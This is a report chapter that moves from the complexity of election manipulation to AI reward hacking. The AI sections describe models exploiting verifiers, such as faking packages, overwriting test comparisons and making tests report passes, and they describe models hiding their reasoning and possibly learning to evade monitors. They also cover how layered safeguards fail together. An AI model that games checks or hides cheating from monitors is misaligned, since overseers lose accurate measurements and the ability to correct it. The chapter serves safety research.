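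They argued that a sensible voting rule should usually meet these conditions. Ranking a candidate higher ought to help that candidate, or the ballot loses its meaning. And as the number of voters grows, the candidates' scores tend to move apart, so a few manipulators will rarely face a near tie between two leaders, and even more rarely one among three.

To check this, they simulated voters who make errors about which candidates are better, and drew 1,000 manipulable elections at random for each setting. With three candidates, one manipulator and quite noisy votes, the share that met both conditions approached 100 percent for every common rule they tested as the number of voters grew. With five candidates, the same happened for every rule except STV. Their test for STV gave a low estimate, because it counted an election as a failure if the manipulator could change who dropped out in two rounds,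 even if this didn't affect the winner.

The attack needs a fast way to compute the winner. Using a voting rule that is hard to run gives little protection, because officials have to run it too, and if they can do it in reasonable time, so can the manipulators.

### Coalitions and hard distributions

Groups of manipulators face a different problem, because they have to coordinate their ballots. If some votes carry more weight than others, as shareholders' votes do, coordinating them is NP-hard under several voting rules, even with three candidates. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) studied this problem in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections* for scoring rules, in which each place on a ballot earns a candidate a fixed number of points.

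Their attack is greedy. The coalition's members choose their ballots one at a time, using scores updated after each ballot. Each member puts the desired candidate first and ranks the others from lowest to highest current score, so that the strongest rival gets the fewest points. Any manipulation the attack finds will work, but it may miss one that exists.

To make the test demanding, Procaccia and Rosenschein defined a "junta distribution", which is meant to concentrate on hard cases. The problem must remain NP-hard when restricted to elections in the distribution, and both possible answers must be reasonably common, so that a program can't do well by always giving the same answer. For one such distribution, they proved that the greedy attack's failure rate falls at least in inverse proportion to the size of the coalition. With three candidates and 100 manipulators, the proof implies that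 the attack fails in at most about 4 percent of cases.

These results hold for a fixed number of candidates, and the definition of a hard distribution is disputable. *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* gives a construction for satisfiability, another NP-hard problem, which suggests that the three core conditions are too weak by themselves. But the greedy attack also did well when votes were uniformly random, so the evidence doesn't depend entirely on that definition.

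### How often a random lie succeeds

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that at least one manipulable set of rankings exists. If such sets were extremely rare, nobody would need to worry about them. Several mathematicians therefore worked out how common they must be if all rankings are equally likely.

Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan published the first general result in 2008, for three candidates. A later version, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011), considers a random voter who replaces her true ranking with a random one. If the voting rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all candidates alike, and there are *n* voters, this lie succeeds with a probability of at least a constant times *ε*²/*n*. Here *ε* is the share of all possible sets of rankings on which the winner would have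 to change for the rule to become a dictatorship.

Friedgut and colleagues admit that their result for three candidates has no direct bearing on computational hardness, because a voter has only six possible ballots and can easily find the best one. To bear on hardness, the result had to cover any number of candidates, with a chance of successful manipulation that didn't shrink too quickly as that number grew.

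Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, achieved this for neutral rules with four or more candidates. Their random lie shuffles four neighbouring names in one voter's ranking. With *q* candidates, it succeeds with probability at least *ε*² / (10^9 *n*^4 *q*^34). They concluded that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely.

Many real elections are not neutral, meaning that their rules don't treat all candidates alike. In 2010, for example, a dead man on the ballot for the New York State Senate received 828 votes but could not be elected. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011), which gives this example, removes the neutrality requirement. Its lower bound for *k* candidates is *ε*^15 / (10^41 *n*^68 *k*^167), where *ε* is now the distance from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate.

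These formulas matter because they are polynomial. Each time the number of candidates doubles, the guaranteed chance of success in the formula of Isaksson and colleagues falls by the same factor, 2^34, or about 17 billion. Adding candidates therefore can't protect an election against random lies the way a longer key protects a cipher against guessing.

However, the bounds are useless as estimates for an actual election. With ten voters, four candidates and *ε* = 0.1, the neutral formula guarantees a success rate of only about 3 in 10^36, and the general one about 3 in 10^225. A voter who tried all 24 possible ballots would do far better. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimize them. The theorems rule out one kind of protection for very large elections, but they don't show that anyone can manipulate a small one.

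### Run times on real computers

In *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, a short overview from 2010, Toby Walsh writes that one reason to run experiments is that theoretical results often describe what happens as elections grow without limit and may hide enormous constants, whereas real elections are limited in size.

Walsh tested STV with a program that either finds a ballot that would elect a chosen candidate or proves that there is none. He improved an earlier algorithm, whose running time grows at most in proportion to 1.62^*m* for *m* candidates, by abandoning any line of search in which the chosen candidate is eliminated and by stopping at the first success. The table gives average times on an ordinary desktop computer of the period, for random ballots and equal numbers of voters and candidates.

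| Voters and candidates | Earlier algorithm | Walsh's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of each | 0.63 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 64 of each | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 128 of each | 6,538 seconds | 177 seconds |

For 128 candidates, the worst-case bound of 1.62^*m* is more than 10^26, but the improved program examined only about 159,000 positions on average. Its run time rose about 59-fold between the last two rows, so a large enough election would take it too long to solve, but few elections have even 128 candidates. When Walsh kept the number of voters fixed, the work grew by about 0.8 percent with each extra candidate, compared with 62 percent in the worst-case bound.

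Random ballots are a poor model of real voters, who tend to agree with one another. Walsh therefore repeated the experiment with correlated votes. He also used real votes from a university hiring committee and from ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft. The results were similar, although he had to reuse the same few ballots and duplicate candidates to create larger elections. Almost all of the millions of elections he tested were either easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe.

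The searches took longest when there were many voters and many candidates, but in those elections a single ballot hardly ever changed the result. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, the share of random elections that any single voter can manipulate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. Large elections are fairly safe from lone manipulators because one vote rarely matters, and they would be even if everyone could compute the best ballot instantly.

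A coalition doesn't have this limitation. In Walsh's STV experiments, about √*n* manipulators casting the same ballot against *n* other voters (ten against a hundred, for example) could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. Larger coalitions also found it easier to work out how to vote.

### The defence of worst-case study

Faliszewski and colleagues replied to this line of work in 2008. They considered worst-case analysis a natural first step, since there is no point in asking how often a problem is hard if a fast method always solves it. They also objected that the results showing manipulation is often easy depended on particular distributions of votes or unproven assumptions, and that some used definitions of tractability so loose that even a problem no computer can solve would qualify.

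One objection in *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* is that Procaccia and Rosenschein describe their result as one about average-case complexity, when it shows only that a heuristic is usually right. In the technical sense, a problem is easy on average only if some method always gives the right answer and has a short average running time. Suppose a quick heuristic is wrong in one election in a thousand, and correcting each error takes 2^100 steps. The average over all elections is then about 2^90 steps, which is too many to carry out.

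This is a fair correction to the theory, but it should give election organisers little reassurance, because a manipulator who succeeds in 999 elections out of a thousand does not need to succeed in the last one.

A more serious limitation is that the results depend on particular distributions of votes. Friedgut and colleagues note that no such result can hold for every distribution, because a distribution might produce only sets of votes that nobody can manipulate. They gave three reasons why hardness might still be useful despite the theorem for neutral rules: real votes are not uniformly random, real rules may not be neutral, and perhaps only a few voters can find a useful lie. Mossel and Rácz removed the second reason, but the other two remain.

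Manipulators may also know less than these studies assume. Conitzer and Sandholm's attacks and the STV program both start from a complete list of everyone else's votes, which voters rarely have. Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, shows that incomplete information makes manipulation intractable under many common rules. This may well help in practice, but it is another result about computational complexity and doesn't establish how often a manipulator with a good opinion poll would succeed.

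### Which elections are hard

*Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) uses the veto rule to illustrate an election that is computationally hard to manipulate. Each voter vetoes one candidate, and whoever has the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat are running, votes have different weights, and the honest voters have cast vetoes with a total weight of 10, all against Cat. A coalition with a total weight of 20 wants Cat to win, and Cat wins ties. The coalition has to give Ann and Bob vetoes with a total weight of at least 10 each, so it must split its votes into two groups of exactly equal weight.

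Weights of 7, 6, 4 and 3 can be divided into two groups with equal totals, because 7 + 3 and 6 + 4 both make 10, but weights of 8, 6 and 6 can't. Dividing a list of numbers this way is NP-hard in general and closely related to the knapsack problem. In the experiments, the search began to require a lot of computation when the weights had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members. For a coalition of thirty, those weights would go up to about a billion.

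One more honest voter is enough to make the problem easy. Suppose this voter's veto has a weight of 6 and the coalition has weights of 8, 6 and 6, which can't be split evenly. If the new voter vetoes Ann, the coalition can put its 8 on Ann and the other 12 on Bob, and Cat wins. If the new voter vetoes Cat, her total rises to 16, and the coalition would need 32 to push both rivals that high but has only 20. Walsh found the same in simulations when the extra vote had a weight similar to the others. He also gave a heuristic argument that when votes are independent, hard cases become exponentially rare as elections grow.

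The NP-hardness proofs were correct, but they relied on elections as finely balanced as this one, which are rare in practice. The organisers can't make such elections more common because they don't control how people vote, whereas a cryptographer can choose how to generate keys. Conitzer and Sandholm mention that counting only ballots that contain the solution to a difficult factoring problem would make any voting rule hard to manipulate, but then honest voters couldn't cast valid ballots either.

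They also describe a rule that doesn't rely on hardness. It picks two candidates at random and elects whichever of them more voters prefer. Whichever pair is drawn, a voter does best by ranking the one she prefers higher. An honest ballot does this for every pair, so she can't gain by lying. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because the rule uses chance. But the rule can choose a worse winner. With ten candidates, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others wins only if she is drawn, which happens one time in five.

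## Reward checkers in AI training and evaluation

Developers who reward an AI agent for passing tests count on the agent not finding a way to pass without doing the work. They often leave this assumption unstated, whereas the theorists who hoped computational hardness would protect elections stated a similar one. The agent also has an advantage over a dishonest voter, because in training it may attempt the same kind of task thousands of times and get a score after each attempt.

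### How training strengthens an exploit

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, and the verifier's score for each attempt is the reward. Training reinforces whatever the agent did in the high-scoring attempts. If an exploit and an honest solution both score 1, training strengthens both, because the score does not distinguish them. Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking.

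Suppose that 4 percent of an agent's first attempts solve the task honestly, 1 percent exploit the verifier and 95 percent fail. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of an honest solution and of an exploit, both relative to failure. After ten rounds, about 79 percent of attempts are honest solutions, 20 percent are exploits and 2 percent fail. The pass rate has risen from 5 to 98 percent, but one in five passes is still an exploit.

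Learning to exploit the checker on one task can also make a model more likely to exploit checkers on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models that were trained in an environment where they could override the program that checked their answers, then tested on a separate set of programming problems. One model with 7 billion parameters exploited the tests in 4 percent of cases before training and 41 percent afterwards. It couldn't reuse the exploit it had learned, and instead wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into its code.

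Telling the agent not to cheat helps only a little. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* tested five prompts, ranging from requesting exploits to prohibiting them, in the experiment described earlier with four open models and a leaky evaluator. Prohibitions delayed and reduced exploits but didn't prevent them. When the prompt discouraged exploits, the models' written reasoning also often hid or disguised what they were doing.

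### When a reward has no exploit

Perhaps developers could find a reward that is imperfect but still safe to maximize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is the reward they actually use. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. Write *J*(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

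*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an improvement on the proxy can never make the true result worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room. That proxy sometimes ranks a worse set of rooms equal to a better one, but never above it.

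This changes once the agent can act at random. Suppose every correct function passes the coding agent's twenty date tests. One agent always submits the lookup table, while another writes a correct function half the time and a function that fails the tests the other half. The first agent's average score is 1 and the second's is 0.5, but only the second ever writes a correct function.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy reward can be hacked if the agent may use any policy, including random ones. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and proxies that give every policy the same reward.

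The proof is short if the agent may toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, they agree on a best and a worst policy. Suppose a third policy earns as much proxy reward as a coin that picks the best policy 30 percent of the time, but as much true reward as a coin that picks it 60 percent of the time. A 45 percent coin then earns more proxy reward than the third policy but less true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is therefore unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

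The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. It also requires a set of policies that includes every small variation on at least one of them. The result still holds if the agent is restricted to policies that score nearly as high as possible or are nearly deterministic. It no longer holds if the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, where some useful unhackable proxy exists as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

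Language models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem gives reason to expect exploits in an imperfect verifier. But Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach the policies that the proxy misranks. For example, a robot could in principle earn a low dishwashing score by solving climate change instead. The definition also counts a proxy as hackable when the loss of true reward is tiny. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

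Neither definition depends on how likely an optimizer is to find the bad policy. Developers who use a hackable proxy have to limit the possible policies, limit the optimization, or assume that the search will miss the bad policies.

### How many verifiers have known exploits

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues looked for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works by typing commands into a computer. The researchers told three leading models to pass each task's verifier without doing the task, but didn't show them the verifier's code. Another model then judged every attempt that passed and classed 3,632 of them as exploits.

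The exploits came from 409 tasks, or 22 percent of the total. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare models, 47 of 89 tasks had at least one exploit. Zeng and colleagues manually checked the first 49 tasks with a reported exploit and found no false alarms.

In one task, agents had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions on a server. Some installed empty packages with the right names. Others started a dummy process that looked like the display software, or replaced the program that lists available resolutions with a script that printed the three expected ones. Blocking any one of these exploits would still have left the other two available.

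The 409 exploited tasks are a minimum, because the three models that failed to exploit the other 1,451 couldn't see the verifier. A stronger or better-informed attacker might exploit many of those. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes how researchers at UC Berkeley built an agent that scored 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-fixing tasks, by making every test report a pass.

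### Repairing verifiers with a weaker model

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether a weaker model could repair verifiers well enough to withstand attacks by stronger models. For Terminal Bench, they used GPT-5.6 Luna to repair the verifiers and later had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attack them.

Their system first separates the verifier from the agent. It runs a known solution on a throwaway copy of the computer, notes which files change, and lists the files a solution needs to deliver. When an agent finishes, the system copies only those files to a fresh sandbox, and the verifier runs there. An agent that replaces the Python interpreter on its own computer gains nothing, because the verifier uses a clean copy.

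After that, the system alternates between attack and repair. Luna gets the task, the verifier's code and the list of files, and has three attempts to earn the reward without doing the work. If a judge confirms an exploit, a fixer, also Luna, studies the attack and proposes a change to the verifier, the list of files or the agent's environment.

The repair then has to pass three checks. A reviewer rejects it if it weakens the tests or changes the task. Honest solutions collected earlier must still pass. Finally, a new solver that hasn't seen the verifier must be able to complete the task. If any check fails, the fixer gets the reason and tries again. Once a repair passes, Luna attacks the new version, for up to fifteen rounds. The whole process cost about $1.45 per task in model fees.

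In one task, fixing a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, Luna first submitted its own tests in place of the real ones. After the fixer blocked this, Luna disabled the function that compares the program's answers with the correct ones. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and Luna overwrote that too. In later attacks, Luna made up answers, skipped tests or ended the run early. Opus 5 then attacked the final version with access to the verifier's code and failed in all three attempts. It succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, based on attacks collected beforehand.

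The checks on repairs matter because a verifier can stop every exploit by rejecting every submission, and such a verifier is one of the trivial proxies in Skalse's theorem. Without the checks, the system blocked slightly more attacks, but Opus 5's success rate when solving the tasks honestly was 71 percent, compared with 91 percent with the checks.

The table gives the results for Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as percentages of attempts, with three attempts per task in each condition. For the attacks in the third column, Opus 5 received descriptions of eight published exploits but not the verifier's code.

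| State of the verifiers | Attack without the code | Attack with published exploits | Attack with the code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
| After separation | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

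The first two rounds helped most, each cutting the success rate of attacks made with access to the code by almost ten percentage points. Over the next thirteen rounds, that rate fell by about one point per round. The success rate of attacks made without the code barely fell after the fifth round. Someone who tested only those attacks might have concluded that the work was finished, although the later rounds were still removing exploits that a better-informed attacker could use.

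### What the gap between 12 and 63 percent measures

After fifteen rounds, Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1 percent of attempts without the verifier's code and 63.1 percent of attempts on the same tasks with it. The 51-percentage-point gap is an estimate of how much these verifiers depend on the attacker not knowing how they work. If every attempt that succeeded without the code would also have succeeded with it, then about 58 percent of the failures without the code happened only because Opus 5 lacked it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, 63.1 percent is the figure to plan around.

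The gap was even larger on 53 tasks from KernelBench, where an agent writes fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs). After the repairs, 81.1 percent of Opus 5's attacks succeeded when it had the code, and none succeeded without it.

Separation caused much of this dependence. It reduced the success rate of attacks made without the code by about 40 percentage points, but of attacks made with the code by only three. Most of the exploits were still there but were harder to guess. The published exploits became nearly useless, and Opus 5 did better without them after separation, presumably because they directed its attention to methods that no longer worked. A test that used only known attacks would have made the defence look almost perfect, as with the standard attacks on image classifiers.

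But the gap is an imperfect measure of how much a verifier relies on attackers' ignorance. An attacker without the code still knows the task, can guess what a verifier would check, and may find out more. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, saw GPT-5.6 Sol hide exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests (METR, 2026). An agent in training could learn a verifier's weaknesses from its scores over thousands of attempts, so its success rate may rise above the rate measured over three attempts.

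Seeing the code may also make an attacker more inclined to look for exploits. In an earlier study, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found that exploits by OpenAI's o3 were more than 43 times as common on one set of research tasks as on a set of more general ones. The researchers suggested as one explanation that o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks, which made it easier to bypass and may also have given o3 the idea. They added that those tasks may also have been harder. Seeing the code probably has less effect on whether attackers look for exploits in Zeng and colleagues' tests, since they told every attacker to do so.

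The worst-case rate could be higher than the 63.1 percent of attacks that succeeded with the code available, because a stronger model, or the same model with more attempts, might find exploits in the tasks where attacks failed. The figures also don't estimate how vulnerable benchmarks are in general, because the 102 tasks were all ones that Luna could both solve and exploit.

### Giving the weaker attacker more information

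Luna stands in for a stronger attacker, and seeing the verifier's code partly makes up for its lack of skill. To measure how much this helps, Zeng and colleagues repeated the repairs with the code hidden from Luna. Opus 5, which could still see the code in the final test, then succeeded in 91.2 percent of attempts, up from 63.1 percent when Luna could see the code during the repairs. Fifteen rounds of repair with the code hidden from Luna lowered the success rate by only about five points compared with separation alone.

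Without the code, the process also cost about a third as much. This suggests that Luna often found nothing and the system stopped early, even though nearly every verifier still had an exploit that Opus 5 could find.

The system labels a verifier "robust" if, after at least one successful repair, the attacker's three attempts on the current version all fail to earn the reward. Zeng and colleagues call this "an empirical stopping outcome rather than a security guarantee". One KernelBench task was to write a faster program for averaging numbers on a GPU. Attacks by GPT-5.6 Terra, which replaced Luna on KernelBench, led to five repairs. Terra's next three attacks failed, so the system labelled the verifier robust. Opus 5 later beat it by doing the calculation on the CPU and giving the GPU only tiny jobs. The verifier timed only the GPU, so the program appeared extremely fast.

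### When cheating distorts the measurement of ability

Exploits also affect tests that people use to decide how dangerous a model is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it improves the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids.

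The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual practice, may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a bug in the test instead of for the skill the test was meant to measure. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged, partly from other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model's abilities were not far ahead of its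 rivals'.

Even the lowest figure assumes that METR caught all the cheating. Any exploit it missed would count as an honest success, so the measurement depends on both the model's skill at finding exploits and the testers' skill at detecting them.

### Ability and willingness

The evidence is mixed on whether exploits become more common as models improve. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 54 percent of one set of tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

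*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. The rate of reward hacking showed no significant trend over time, although it fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. *SpecBench* (2026) compares scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap between the two was smaller for stronger models but never reached zero.

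One reason for the disagreement is that stronger models can solve more tasks without cheating. On a fixed set of tasks, the exploit rate may therefore fall as models improve, even if they cheat just as often on the tasks they can't solve. Gabor and colleagues couldn't rule out that reward hacking had moved to harder tasks. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem because no model can pass its tasks honestly.

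An exploit rate also combines the chance that an agent finds an exploit with the chance that it uses one it has found. An agent that finds an exploit in every task but uses only one in fifty has a rate of 2 percent. So does an agent that finds an exploit in one task in fifty and uses it every time. The second agent will exploit far more tasks once it gets better at searching. The first already finds an exploit in every task, so its rate will rise only if it becomes more willing to use them.

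Zeng and colleagues told the models to attack, so the results mostly reflect the models' ability to do so. On the original 102 tasks, without the verifier's code, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23 percent of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44 percent and Opus 5 in 70 percent.

To measure an agent's willingness to cheat, researchers can plant an exploit that is easy to find. In one task from Phan, Yang and colleagues' *CheatBench* (2026), an agent has to use what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken. The image file contains a note on where the correct coordinates are stored. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the coordinates, but not if it only notices the note. Across ten categories of task, the average cheating rate ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7.

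Opus 5 was the best of Zeng and colleagues' three attackers, and Opus 5.5 is a later model in the same series. If Opus 5.5 is at least as good at finding exploits, its low rate on CheatBench mostly reflects unwillingness to use them. A developer who relies on that unwillingness is claiming, as described at the beginning of this report, that the agent won't look for exploits or won't use those it finds. That claim can become false even if the agent's ability stays the same, for example if further training rewards an exploit.

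How readily a model cheats also varies a great deal with the task. Opus 5.5 never cheated in half of the task categories but did so in 62 percent of attempts at mathematical research, where it could open a planted proof. Phan and colleagues report that earlier models cheated less than current ones even when they had found an opportunity. In a later test of just 25 scenarios, the security company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring in 0.8 percent of cases, compared with 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

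Models can cheat even when they understand what the user wants. After o3 planned an exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

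In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models playing a series of text games often needed several games to discover a planted exploit. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A short test may therefore end before the first discovery and greatly underestimate how often a model would use the exploit in a long deployment. Planted exploits also don't test how hard an agent will search for one that nobody planted.

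Developers can try to make an agent less willing to exploit its checker by using a monitor to detect exploits and penalizing the agent for them. METR warns that this also rewards exploits the monitor misses, and suggests using each detection to repair the verifier instead. A year later, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because it meant OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if future models cheated much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

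## How safeguards fail as the optimizer grows stronger

After fifteen rounds of repairs, Claude Opus 5 still beat the verifiers in 63 percent of its attempts when it could read their code. A stronger model would presumably do better, so developers who want to keep a safeguard need to know how fast its failure rate will rise. The rate may rise a little with each new model, which leaves time to respond, or a safeguard that has held for years may fail almost completely against the next one.

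### Slopes and cliffs

We can plot expected harm against search strength. Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Under graceful degradation, the curve rises slowly and visibly. In a cliff-edge failure, a small increase in search strength produces a large jump in expected harm.

The second term, "cliff edge effect", comes from nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines it as severely abnormal conditions that arise when a small change in some parameter or input abruptly moves a facility from one state to another. For example, floodwater ten centimetres below the top of a flood wall doesn't affect the pumps behind it, but a rise of twenty centimetres may stop them all.

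AISI's simulated company network seems to have failed suddenly in this way. It stopped every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol but none of the completed runs by GPT-6 Astra, although a configuration error helped Astra.

A safeguard against long attacks can fail abruptly even if the attacker improves steadily. Suppose an attack has twenty steps and fails if any step fails. An attacker who gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes about 1 percent of its attacks. At 90 percent per step it completes 12 percent, at 95 percent it completes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 82 percent. Testers who counted only completed attacks would see almost no successes until the attacker was already good at every step.

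### What makes a cliff

How safeguards fail as the optimizer grows stronger depends partly on how much a single exploit can defeat. An agent that memorises the expected answers for one programming task gains the reward for that task, while an agent that makes a shared test program record every result as a pass gains the reward for every task that uses that program.

An exploit can spread among copies of an agent. Suppose a thousand copies work separately, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain exploit this year. If they can't share it, the expected number of copies that use it is one. If the first copy to find it can tell the rest, there is about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) that all thousand use it, which raises the expected number to about 632. Retraining can also spread an exploit, since every copy of the next version inherits whatever the training reinforced.

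When an exploit leaves no trace, a safeguard's gradual failure can seem sudden, because developers may not notice the harm until it is too large to miss.

Developers usually hope to prevent all this by using several safeguards together, and whether that works depends on what the safeguards have in common.

### Layers that share a weakness

In March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators and other electrical equipment. The plant had several sources of power, but one wave could reach most of them. *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), a summary of an IAEA publication by the engineering firm SGH, lists among the lessons of the accident that plants need enough margin to avoid cliff edges, where a slightly more severe event causes a much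 worse outcome, and that their levels of defence should be independent.

Suppose an AI developer uses a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer, and each misses 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1 percent of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if all three miss the same attacks, 10 percent get through, the same share as with one layer.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose each of three layers misses 10 percent of attacks. If 1 percent of attacks use a trick that beats every layer, and the layers fail independently on the rest, about 1.07 percent of attacks get past all three. That is about eleven times the 0.1 percent that would get through if the layers were fully independent. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the rate only to 1.01 percent. With fully independent layers, a fourth would lower it from 0.1 percent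 to 0.01 percent.

AI safeguards can easily share a weakness. A developer may build the filter and the monitor from the same language model, or show the reviewer only the monitor's summary. Developers can check for this by collecting attacks that beat the first safeguard and counting how many also beat the second. If the two fail independently, the second should miss about the same share of these attacks as it misses overall. If it misses 10 percent of attacks overall but 60 percent of those that beat the first, the two have a lot of weaknesses in common.

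The result of this check holds only for the attacks it included. An optimizer rewarded only for beating every layer will search for attacks that get past all of them, much as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a separate bug in each of two proof checkers.

Independent layers also lose their advantage quickly as each one weakens. If a stronger optimizer raises the failure rate of each of three layers from 10 to 50 percent, the combined failure rate rises from 0.1 to 12.5 percent. That is a 125-fold increase, compared with a fivefold increase for each layer. Adding layers lowers expected harm, but it also makes that harm grow by a larger factor as the optimizer gets stronger.

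### How long a margin lasts

Some safeguards fail only when an attacker can do a certain amount of work, so we can estimate how long they will last. Suppose the easiest exploit takes *C* units of work, the attacker can do *B* units, and *B* doubles every *d* months. The safeguard's margin is *k* = log₂(*C*/*B*) doublings, so it lasts *k* × *d* months.

If a safeguard would take an expert 1,000 hours to break and an optimizer can do 16 hours' worth of expert work, the optimizer's capacity must grow by a factor of 62.5, or about six doublings, to break it. At one doubling every four months, that would take about two years.

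A cipher with a 128-bit key has a margin of 58 doublings against an attacker who can make 2^70 guesses. At the same rate, that margin lasts about 19 years. Switching to a 256-bit key takes little extra computation and adds 128 doublings, which last another 43 years. The developers of the first safeguard have no such option. To gain four more months, they must find a way to make it take 2,000 expert hours to break, and then 4,000 hours for the next four months.

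This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 16 hours resemble METR's time horizons, which don't measure how much work an attack takes. A search that takes one expert 1,000 hours may divide into short pieces, and a developer or criminal could run thousands of copies of the model on them at once. The 1,000-hour estimate may also be wrong, and if testers overestimated it by a factor of eight, the margin is a year shorter. For the cipher, a four-month doubling time is probably too pessimistic, since the computing power available for guessing keys has grown much more slowly.

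The margin is also only an average, so the developers face some risk from the first day, and that risk rises as the optimizer grows stronger. Suppose the exploit turns up at random, on average once in 1,000 hours of searching. A 16-hour search today has a 1.6 percent chance of finding it. After a year, the optimizer can search for the equivalent of 128 hours, and the chance is 12 percent. After two years, it is 64 percent.

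A new idea can remove many doublings at once. The attack on HAWK-512 removed at least 42, which would take fourteen years at one doubling every four months.

### A gradual decline: optimizing against a reward model

Researchers have measured one kind of decline, called overoptimization, in detail. It occurs with reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores as the reward when they train language models. Because the reward model makes mistakes, an optimizer that pushes the score high enough makes the answers worse.

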